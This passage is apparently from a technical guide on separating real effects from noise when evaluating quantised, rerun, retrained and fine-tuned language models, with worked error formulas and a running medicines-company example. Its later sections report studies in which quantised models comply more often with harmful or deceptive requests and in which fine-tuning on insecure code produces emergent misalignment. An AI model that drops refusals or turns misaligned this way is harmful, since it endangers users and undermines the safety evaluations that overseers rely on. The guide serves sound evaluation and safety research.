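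The rule also helps find faults, because flips on confident answers suggest a cause other than rounding. Kasa and colleagues found such flips when they changed only the amount of blank padding in a text. In some of their classifiers, the padding changed the position number of every word, so the model received a different input. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) converted image classifiers to 8 bits with several tools. Narrow margins predicted the flips when a conversion kept the model's accuracy, but conversions that reduced accuracy also flipped confident answers.

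### Can quantisation itself count as harmless variation?

Many operators already treat quantisation as harmless. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that compressed models usually inherit the safety evaluation of the full-precision original and are rarely checked again. An evaluator who used quantisation as the reference variation would go further, excusing any later change of the same size, and would need direct evidence that quantisation leaves safety-related behaviour acceptable.

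Most of the evidence suggests that 8-bit quantisation has little effect on safety and bias. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found that Q8_0 changed the refusal rates of small models by at most 2.6 percentage points. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 50 quantised models and found that only about 2% of overall bias scores changed significantly under their 8-bit method. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 8-bit models were mostly about as biased as the originals. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Gemma-7B gave safe answers to 92.9% of jailbreak prompts at full precision, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while two 8-bit versions scored 92.4% and 93.1%.

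Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked for stereotyped answers to questions where the right answer was "unknown". They selected the questions on which the original model had given no stereotyped answer in five sampled runs, then measured the share that received at least one from the quantised model. This share was 0.1 to 0.9% at 8 bits and 2.2 to 5.6% at 4 bits. The original's share is zero because of how they selected the questions. Five fresh runs of the original might well have produced some stereotyped answers too, so the 8-bit figures could be entirely sampling noise.

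8-bit quantisation can still change a model's behaviour substantially. One standard 8-bit conversion changed 30% of the decisions of Khan and Tiwari's model. Keeping a single type of layer in full precision reduced this to 2.9%.

The evidence conflicts much more at 4 bits, even for the same behaviour. In Kadadekar's tests, Q4_K_M changed refusal rates by no more than 2.7 points. But in 7 of 11 builds made with two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, while a standard measure of text quality fell by less than 2 points or rose. The two most extreme builds, both of a one-billion-parameter Llama, gained about 8 points on that quality measure. Rounding alone can't easily explain such a gain, so a difference in prompt format or engine may have contributed. Gemma-7B was as safe under AWQ and GPTQ as at full precision.

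Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that one 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive, compared with 42.7% for the original. With 300 prompts, the difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so the increase is probably real. On a set of harmful requests, compliance was 4.3 points higher than the original's for the same version and 3.7 points lower for an AWQ version, and chance could explain either result. On a smaller Qwen model, compliance rose by 21 points at 4 bits, but the share of repetitive, incoherent replies also rose, from 3% to 42%, and the grader may have counted some of these as compliance.

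Average bias scores can also hide changes for particular groups. Hua and colleagues found significant changes in 9 to 13% of overall scores with 4-bit methods, about half of them improvements. Biased answers about short people became 14.1 points less common in one 4-bit model, while biased answers about men became 18.6 points more common in another. Even where the average bias score hadn't changed significantly, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased.

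Researchers disagree about whether quantisation creates new faults or makes existing ones more frequent. Rath and Maliakkal call the stereotyped answers they found new. The quantised agents in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* mostly made mistakes that the originals already made occasionally, and only 0.18% of their failures were new. The second account has better support, because five runs are too few to show that the original would never give a particular answer. An answer with a 10% chance of appearing on each run will be missing from all five runs 59% of the time. If the second account is right, an evaluator can find many of a quantised model's likely faults in advance by sampling the original repeatedly. But a fault that was rare in the original can still do far more harm once it becomes common.

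Quantisation to 4 bits is therefore unsuitable as a general reference for harmless variation. A particular 8-bit build may be suitable once it has passed direct tests of the behaviours that matter, but on the two decision models, using it as the reference would still mean counting changes to about 1 or 2% of decisions as harmless. Using restarts of the original on llama.cpp would mean counting none.

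A better reference for a quantised build is often a second build made the same way. Many quantisation methods use a sample of data to decide how to round, and the choice of sample is arbitrary. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, two 8-bit builds made with different samples disagreed with each other about as often as a build disagreed with the original. An evaluator can use the disagreement between two such builds to judge whether a new way of quantising the same model changes more than the choice of sample does. If the medicines company serves its model at 4 bits, it should quantise the baseline and the fine-tune the same way and compare those builds, because they are the versions its customers would use.

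## Variation from sampling seeds, repeated runs and agent environments

Rerunning a test shows how much the score varies between runs, but not how much it depends on the choice of questions. An evaluator has to estimate both, because averaging more runs reduces only the first source of error.

### Item error and rerun error

The choice of questions causes *item error*, which Wang calls data noise, and the luck of each run causes *rerun error*, or prediction noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explained to evaluators how to calculate both. For a test of n questions, run K times,

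item error = √( Var(x) / n )

rerun error = √( average of x(1 − x) / nK )

total error = √( item error² + rerun error² )

Here x is the model's long-run chance of getting a particular question right, and Var(x) is the variance of x across questions.

Suppose the medicines company has a second test, with 500 free-text questions, and runs its baseline five times. The model always gets 250 questions right, always gets 50 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 200. Its expected score is 70%, Var(x) is 0.11, and the average of x(1 − x) is 0.10. The errors, in percentage points, are:

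| | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Item error | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Rerun error | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| Total error | 2.05 | 1.61 |

No number of reruns could bring the total below 1.48 points.

A common mistake is to treat the 2,500 answers as independent. This gives an error of 0.92 points, which is too small for a claim about medical questions in general and too large for a claim about these 500. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) includes a formula that assumes this independence, although the intervals in its results correctly use each question's average.

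In its guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are claiming. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from *generalised accuracy*, which covers all similar questions. Rerun error affects estimates of both, but error from the choice of questions affects only generalised accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark but not on similar questions in general. Keller and colleagues also fit a regression that estimates the difficulty of each question. On tests of 22 models, it gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

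These formulas tend to give error bars that are too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using them there. The company's 500 questions are enough, but a subset of 40 about children's doses is too small.

Wang recommends estimating rerun error from the variation between runs on each question, rather than from the spread of the five total scores. In a simulation of five runs on 100 questions, each with an even chance of a correct answer, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate. The question-level method assumes that random variation on one question is unrelated to random variation on another. This is reasonable for sampling seeds, but not when an outage spoils fifty answers at once.

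Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove rerun error. For example, if a model's chance x of being right on a set of true/false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1 at a temperature of 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6. At a temperature of zero, each chance above a half becomes 1 and each below becomes 0, so rerun error vanishes but Var(x) rises to 1/4. A single run is as noisy as before, and averaging repeated runs no longer reduces the noise. Wang found a similar pattern on the coding test CRUXEval, where total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 but item error made up more of it at 0.2. Where a model answers with a single token, Miller suggests recording the probability of the correct token, which removes rerun error without changing the model's behaviour.

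### Paired differences and related questions

When two versions answer the same questions, much of the item error cancels. Miller's formula for the error of the gap is

error of the gap = √( (ω² + r₁/K + r₂/K) / n )

where r₁ and r₂ are the averages of x(1 − x) for the two versions, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between their chances of being right. A question that is equally hard for both adds nothing to ω². Rerun error doesn't cancel, because each version has its own luck.

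If the fine-tune resembles the baseline closely enough for ω² to be 0.02, and r is 0.10 for both, one run of each gives an error of 2.1 points and five runs of each give 1.1. Reruns reduce the error much more here than they did for a single score. Wang measured item error and rerun error on many pairs of models and found that rerun error was usually larger after pairing. For training checkpoints that shared a starting point, item error on the programming test SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of rerun error. At that ratio, averaging 36 runs would let an evaluator detect differences about a quarter as large as with one run.

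Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, which fails if the company writes ten questions about each of 50 drugs. A fine-tune that learns something about warfarin may improve on all ten warfarin questions together. *Clustered standard errors* allow for this by adding the products of the deviations of questions in the same group:

clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1/n²) × Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

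The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j about the same drug, d is the difference between the versions' marks on a question, and d̄ is the average difference. A correlation of only 0.1 between questions about the same drug would increase the error by nearly 40%. In Miller's calculations for single models, clustering tripled the error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages.

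### How small differences grow in agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file search or a command line. A program called a *scaffold* passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured rerun error for agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults reported in real software. They ran every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

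The gap between a combination's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. That gap tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by at least two points about a third of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the agents repeatable. Rounding and batching can still change tokens without sampling. Three of the six combinations at zero had a standard deviation above 1.5 points, and none varied less than at its usual temperature. Four varied slightly more, though ten runs are too few to establish that increase. The lower temperature also changed what the test measured. On one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended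 temperature and 20.4% at zero.

One pair of runs at temperature zero shows how a small difference grows. In both, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles pages of results. The first 93 tokens matched, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked for the relevant code in a single file, while the second searched the whole directory, so they read different code. The first inserted its change in the wrong place and broke the program, and the second solved the task.

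Repeated runs usually split early. For DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold, the median split came at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. A split in ordinary text changes only the words that follow, but an agent's commands also change which files it sees and what they contain. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier for this reason, though they didn't compare tasks of different lengths. An early split doesn't always change a task's result, and luck on separate tasks partly averages out in the overall score.

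An agent's average score doesn't show how unreliable it is on individual tasks. With R2E-Gym, the scaffold used in its training, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure matters most to a company that can check the work and retry, and the 15.5% figure to one that can't check it. A candidate could match the baseline's average and still be worse on either measure.

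Repeated runs on one scaffold are also weak evidence of how a model will perform on another. At their recommended temperatures, the model Devstral-2 beat DeepSWE-preview by 32 points on the simpler scaffold but by only half a point on R2E-Gym. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because each benchmark covered so few scaffolds. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold were much more reliable. The medicines company can test a fine-tune on its own scaffold alone if customers will use the model only there, but the result won't show that the underlying model improved.

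### When more memory changes the test

An agent's score also depends on the computer where its commands run. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the AI company Anthropic ran one of its Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that each come with recommended memory and processing power. It kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and tried six resource limits. Under the strictest limit, the system shut down a task's *container*, the isolated environment where its commands run, as soon as the container exceeded the recommended amount.

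| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount (1×) | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount (3×) | 2.1% | About +2 points (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented shutdowns caused by brief spikes in memory use. Most of the attempts that crashed at the strictest limit would have failed anyway, so reducing these errors did not detectably change the score. Variation within this range can serve as reference variation, because the agent faces the same problem and the extra resources only keep the equipment from disrupting its work. The evaluator still has to measure the size of this variation, since a harmless cause can change the score.

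Above three times, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. The agent could now solve more tasks by installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. In one statistical task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data science packages, which exhausts a small container before they write any code. Others write the mathematics with Python's built-in tools. A tight limit favours the second approach, while a generous one lets both succeed. Changing the limit therefore changes which abilities the test measures, so an evaluator shouldn't count the difference as noise.

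Scores within the lower band differed by almost two points, and a p-value of 0.40 doesn't rule out a real difference of that size. If the baseline and the candidate ran under different limits, that difference alone could produce a gain of 1.2 points, so both should run under the same limits. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a higher shutdown limit for each task, chosen so that scores at the two differ only by noise. But even a wide band would pass that check on a small, noisy test, so the evaluator should set a tolerance beforehand.

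The range of score differences to treat as noise depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, giving the agent five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its model service responds more slowly when busy, but it didn't measure the effect. Ten runs on one quiet night wouldn't show this variation, so an evaluator should spread runs over several days.

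### Separating difficulty from inconsistency

Two tests can have the same average score for different reasons. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance by Keller and colleagues, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, they more often gave different answers to the same question. Extra reruns would therefore help more on the second task.

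The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, puts a number on this distinction:

ICC = variance between questions / (variance between questions + variance within questions)

The medicines company's 500-question test has an ICC of 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.10), or 0.52, so differences in difficulty account for about half the variance in single answers. Mustahsan and colleagues calculated the ICC for models with web search on GAIA, a test of research and tool use. They ran each question 64 times. The results for its 26 hardest questions were:

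| | Accuracy | Variance between questions | Variance within questions | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from GPT-5's higher ICC that it was more consistent than GPT-4o as well as more accurate. But their other figures imply that the variance within questions, from run to run, was about twice as high for GPT-5, because GPT-4o consistently failed almost every question. The ICC rose because GPT-5 did much better on some questions than on others. The ICC helps an evaluator decide whether reruns are worthwhile, but it can't by itself show that one version behaves more consistently than another. The variance within questions measures that more directly, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting it too.

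They also found that the ICC took 8 to 32 runs to stabilise. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o's ICC fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Much of that fall probably comes from their formula, which treats the random variation left in each question's average as a difference in difficulty between questions. To correct this, an evaluator can divide the variance within questions by the number of runs and subtract the result from the variance between question averages. With this correction, an evaluator may need fewer runs than they suggest.

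### Refusals that change with the seed

Safety tests often send each harmful request once and record whether the model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI grader labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Across the five seeds, 5% to 12% of requests received more than one label at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% did at temperature 1.

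Some of these changes came from the grader. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests at temperature zero, but the grader labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently. For Llama 3.1, it did so with 1 of 643 identical sets. Many other changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the share of requests whose label changed across all temperatures and seeds fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. In a separate analysis of Llama, the least stable requests were for copyrighted text. Models' training may be less clear on these requests than on those about bombs or self-harm.

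These changes can leave a model's overall refusal rate almost unchanged. Llama had the most unstable labels at a temperature of 1, but Larsen's figures imply that its refusal rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, if requests vary independently. An evaluator could then detect a fairly small change by comparing refusal rates, but a list of the requests that the candidate answered and the baseline refused would mostly contain seed noise unless both versions had been run several times on each request.

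More samples can also reverse a safety ranking. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. This found 6 to 60 times as many requests with at least one harmful reply as drawing a single reply did. One Llama model gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples. Because this count can rise but not fall as samples are added, comparing two versions of a model requires the same number of samples from each.

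### Dividing a fixed budget

If new questions cost nothing, the best use of a fixed number of answers is to ask as many questions as possible once each. Rerun error depends only on the total number of answers, while item error falls with every new question. For the company's comparison of its baseline and fine-tune, 2,500 answers from each version could give:

| Questions | Runs of each question | Error of the gap, in points |
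|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 1.67 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.10 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 0.94 |

But pharmacists would have to write and check 2,000 more questions to reduce the error from 1.10 to 0.94. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) takes such costs into account. The best number of runs per question is

runs = √( (variance within questions / variance between questions) × (cost of a new question / cost of one run of it) )

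For the single-model coding scores in that paper, the first ratio was 0.28, so repeats were worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. A paired comparison uses the variances of the gap between the two versions. The company's ratio is 0.20 / 0.02, or 10, so repeats become worthwhile when a new question costs more than a tenth as much as running it once on both versions. If it costs two and a half times as much, five runs per question on each version is best. The exact number of runs matters little. In the coding study, using five runs when the best number was 16 widened the interval by only 1.3%.

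Dropping tasks to allow more reruns is riskier. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) used published results to find how many tasks could reproduce the decisions of a full benchmark. For AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left 27% of comparisons unresolved when any difference in score counted.

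To choose between more questions and more runs, the company first needs to estimate the variances, which it can't do from single runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact score, but the evaluator can't know that they agree without repeating some. The company could start by running both versions three times on 100 randomly chosen questions, then use the results to decide how to divide the rest of its budget. If it cares only about its existing 500 questions, item error doesn't matter, and it should run every question once before spending the rest of its budget on reruns.

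## Variation from retraining, and how to judge fine-tunes and checkpoints

Each time the medicines company reruns its questions on the fine-tune, it tests the same weights. With enough reruns, it could measure almost exactly how much better this fine-tune scores than the baseline on those questions. It still couldn't conclude that the pharmacy textbooks caused the gain, because training also depends on random choices, such as the order of the examples. With a different training seed, the same textbooks might have produced a model that scored below the baseline.

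### One model, or the recipe behind it

The company could be asking about this particular model or about its recipe, meaning the data, method and settings that produced it. Reruns are enough for the *model question*, which is whether this fine-tune differs from the baseline. That is usually what matters for a release, since customers will use one set of weights. The *recipe question* is whether training on these textbooks tends to improve the score. It matters if the company plans to retrain every month or to buy more textbooks, and answering it takes several training runs:

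error of the recipe's effect = √( s² / R + e² )

Here s is the standard deviation between training runs, R is the number of training runs, and e is the remaining error from reruns and the choice of questions. If s is 1 point, a gain of 1.2 points measured from a single training run has an error of at least 1 point, even if the company reruns the trained model a thousand times.

The same outputs can show a clear difference between models when compared item by item, but not when variation between training seeds is taken into account. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) fine-tuned several models and scored their text by its overlap with reference texts. An item-by-item comparison showed that Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than Llama 3.2 3B, and that Gemma 2 2B did worse than both other small models. When the researchers instead allowed for seed variation, none of these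 differences remained clear on their main measure.

Picking the best of several seeds also confuses the two questions. On average, the best of five runs scores about 1.2 standard deviations above the recipe's mean, and part of that lead may be luck on the test. The company can ship its best model, but it should retest that model on new questions and shouldn't present its score as typical of the recipe. *LODESTAR* (2026), a study of how to choose between candidate answers, ran its detailed tests on the median run of three, which represents the recipe more fairly.

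### How far retraining moves a score

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed:

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The average scores of the three runs range over 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The researchers withdrew five conclusions they had already written up from differences smaller than this between single runs. They put the error from the choice of questions at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at roughly twice that. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the seed variation was about two and a half times as large. But three runs give only a rough estimate, and the 95% interval for the seed standard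 deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

To detect a true difference of Δ between two recipes 90% of the time, an evaluator needs about

runs of each recipe = 2 × ( 3.24 × s / Δ )²

With s at 4.4 points, that means 11 training runs of each recipe to detect a 6.3-point difference and 40 to detect a 3.2-point difference, more than the researchers could afford. Even if the medicines company's seed standard deviation were only 1 point, the company would need 15 runs with the textbooks and 15 without to attribute a 1.2-point gain to the textbooks.

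Seeds affected some behaviours much more than others. All three Qwen models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words. One training run could therefore show that the recipe changed the language of the reasoning, but not that it changed accuracy by three points. An average and standard deviation can also describe the outcomes badly, because the average may not resemble any of the runs. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Llama 2 was fine-tuned on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. The model lost no accuracy with one seed, lost 11% with another, and collapsed entirely with a third.

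Seed noise measured for one training method may not apply to another. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three seeds of one method scored 52.2%, 52.2% and 52.0% on a set of trivia questions, while four seeds of another ranged from 66.5% to 69.9%. On one task in *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), three seeds of one method ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%, while two other methods varied by no more than 1.6 points. Fixing the seed doesn't make training exactly repeatable, although the remaining variation can be small. In *LODESTAR*, retraining with the same seed and data moved the score by 0.10 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.54 between data seeds.

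Very large effects need fewer repeats. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) trained each version of a tutoring model only once, without fixing the seed, so each version started from its own random values. Tutoring collapsed in every test case for every version, including 200 cases that weren't in the training data, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the result.

An evaluator can also pool old training runs. Of the Greek study's 15 fine-tunes of Qwen, the six trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6, and the nine also trained on ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. If the two kinds of training were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times (p = 0.0008). That calculation ignores differences between versions of the training data. Comparing only runs that shared a version left just 16 possible arrangements and raised the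 p-value to 0.125. The effect is probably real, but a planned experiment with the same data versions on both sides would give much better evidence.

### Better models, or luck on the test?

Two training runs can score differently on a test without either model being better in general. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT many times and showed that changing only the random seed could substantially change its test results. Bouthillier and colleagues argued in 2021 that comparisons between methods should account for several sources of variation, including the seed and the choice of data. In 2023, Jordan trained image classifiers repeatedly and found that runs could differ noticeably on a test set but very little on the wider population of images that the set came from.

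This can happen because each run gets a different handful of borderline questions right. Let x be the share of a recipe's models that answer a given question correctly. If luck on one question is unrelated to luck on another, then

variance between seeds on the test = variance in general ability + average of x(1 − x) / n

With 1,000 questions and an average x(1 − x) of 0.10, the last term alone gives a standard deviation of 1 point. If scores varied by that much between seeds, that would not be evidence that any of the models was better at answering questions about medicines. The company could check by testing all the models on a second set of questions. A completely different ranking would mean that the differences were mostly luck.

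The Greek result is too large to be explained by such luck, which would give a standard deviation of less than 2 points on 1,000 questions. The low-scoring run lost about 20 points on logic alone. That run also left out the requested final line far more often, so its low score partly reflects how it presented its answers rather than how well it reasoned.

A small test makes it harder to tell whether retrained models really differ. In *ufakzeka-1*, Teke (2026) trained a Turkish chat model with 151 million parameters. Three seeds of one recipe scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, while the last fourteen checkpoints, covering every recipe he tried, ranged from 75 to 82. If these seeds are typical, luck alone could have produced the whole range of scores across recipes. But the helpfulness test has only about 40 conversations, so it can't show whether some seeds gave more helpful models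 or merely did better on these conversations.

Another of Teke's tests gives clearer evidence of real differences between seeds. It checks 200 times whether the model can still give the user's name after a long story. The same three seeds failed 46, 30 and 59 times, a standard deviation of 14.5 failures. If the trials were independent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 6. Teke now trains three seeds of each recipe and no longer interprets one-point differences.

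### Neighbouring checkpoints as a cheaper measure

Training a large model ten times to measure seed noise is rarely affordable. Heineman and colleagues looked for a substitute in the checkpoints that developers save anyway. They define noise as

noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints' scores / mean of those scores

Suppose the medicines company's last five checkpoints score 69.2, 70.6, 69.8, 70.9 and 69.5. Their mean is 70.0 and their standard deviation is 0.72 points. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a noise level of about 1%, which an evaluator can compare across tests with different scales. If the company had stopped training one checkpoint earlier, its reported score would have been 1.4 points higher.

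Heineman and colleagues measured seed noise by averaging each retrained model's score over its last checkpoints, then taking the standard deviation of these averages across ten models with different initial weights. They measured data-order noise the same way. Because averaging removes most of the variation between checkpoints, these figures understate how much two single checkpoints from separate runs would differ. If seed noise and data-order noise are independent, their variances add.

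They also measured how much scores jumped about over a whole training run of T checkpoints, where U(t) is the score at checkpoint t:

total variation = (1/T) × [ Σ |U(t) − U(t − 1)| − ( U(T) − U(0) ) ]

Subtracting the overall gain prevents steady improvement from counting as noise. The plain standard deviation includes that improvement, so it overstates the noise when scores are still rising.

Checkpoint noise is a good guide to which tests have scores that vary a lot between seeds, and it tracks total variation even more closely (R² of 0.95). But this evidence comes from the initial training of one-billion-parameter models, not from fine-tuning. Neighbouring checkpoints also share a seed and almost all of their training. The last few checkpoints of the Greek run that scored 68.7 might have agreed closely, and an evaluator who saw only those would have had no reason to suspect that the same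 recipe usually scores about 76.

Checkpoint noise is a better reference for a new checkpoint from the same run, but estimating it reliably requires enough checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues compared the standard deviation from 20 checkpoints with the value from the full set of 30. On 34 of 39 benchmarks, the estimate from 20 was within 20% of the full-set value at least 95% of the time. That result is optimistic because the full set included the same 20 checkpoints. If scores are independent and normally distributed, an estimate from 20 checkpoints falls within 20% of the true value about 80% of the time.

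The same measurements help an evaluator choose a test. Heineman and colleagues define *signal* as the gap between the best and worst of a group of comparable models, divided by their mean score, and then divide signal by noise. For models with about 1.5 billion parameters, the results included:

| Benchmark | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.180 | 0.005 | 39.8 |
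| MMLU | 0.139 | 0.010 | 14.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.193 | 0.021 | 9.4 |

ARC Challenge separates these models slightly more than HellaSwag does, but its scores are about four times as noisy. Tests with a higher ratio of separation to noise were better at predicting from small models which training data would suit a large one (R² = 0.63). The ratio depends on which models are compared, and HellaSwag's falls to 8.2 for 32-billion-parameter models because they score so similarly. An evaluator judging a fine-tune should compare the noise with the smallest change that would matter to users, not with the gap between unrelated models.

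Adding questions doesn't always reduce this noise. Scores were noisier across checkpoints on a machine-written benchmark of about 30,000 questions than on 300 questions from ARC Easy, a set of simpler school science questions. Changing the measure can help more. When Heineman and colleagues scored models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, rather than by the number of right answers, the ratio for MBPP, a programming test, rose from 2.0 to 41.8.

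### A neutral fine-tune as a control

Retraining with several seeds can show that a recipe reliably changes a model, but not which part of the recipe is responsible. For that, an evaluator needs a *neutral fine-tune*, which starts from the same model and uses the same method and number of training steps, but learns from harmless data on another subject. The total change then splits into two parts:

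candidate − original = (neutral − original) + (candidate − neutral)

The medicines company could train its baseline on an equal amount of text from plumbing manuals. If the plumbing model scored 70.8% and the pharmacy model 71.2%, then 0.8 points of the pharmacy model's 1.2-point gain might have come from further training on any text. Both scores vary with the random seed, so the company would need several runs of each fine-tune.

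Research on *emergent misalignment* shows why this control matters. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. To check whether training on any code would have this effect, they also fine-tuned models on secure code. Only the models trained on insecure code became misaligned, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

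Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the comparison on 12 open models, with two seeds each. The models completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, and an AI grader scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much more misaligned each model was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
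|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven other models | No consistent or partial effect | No consistent or partial effect |

They conclude that only two of the 12 models show the effect consistently, because only those two had significant results with both seeds. But counting significant results is a poor way to combine seeds. Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average effect (1.5) than Qwen3-235B (1.1), yet it counts as inconsistent. All five models in the table also showed a larger effect with the second seed. If each seed put the examples in the same order for every model, the results for different models wouldn't be fully independent. Two seeds are too few to show which recipes reliably cause misalignment.

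The candidate and the control also have to be trained for the same number of steps. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the gap between the insecure and secure versions stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 steps, then grew sharply. By step 8 the model had acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code. An evaluator who compared a fully trained candidate with a control stopped at step 8 could not separate the effect of the data from the effect of longer training.

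*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses a closer match for most of its 13 datasets. Each control learns from the same prompts as the harmful fine-tune, but with good answers instead of bad ones. The benchmark measures how much of the remaining room for misbehaviour a fine-tune uses up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 10% to 28% is a shift of 0.20. Across eight open models, the average shift was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after control training, so updating the weights on similar prompts doesn't explain the harm.

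However, a control trained on good answers isn't always neutral. The controls became less deceptive, shifting by −0.114, while the harmful fine-tunes shifted by 0.429. Subtracting the controls' shift from the harmful fine-tunes' shift gives 0.543, which is larger than the change that users of the harmful fine-tunes would see.

The Ministral-3-14B control trained on secure code shifted by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code was also the only type of control that didn't share its prompts with the harmful version, so training on code in general may have caused the shift. But the researchers trained each control only once, so an unlucky seed could also have caused it. Retraining that control a few times would help separate the two explanations.

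### When ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

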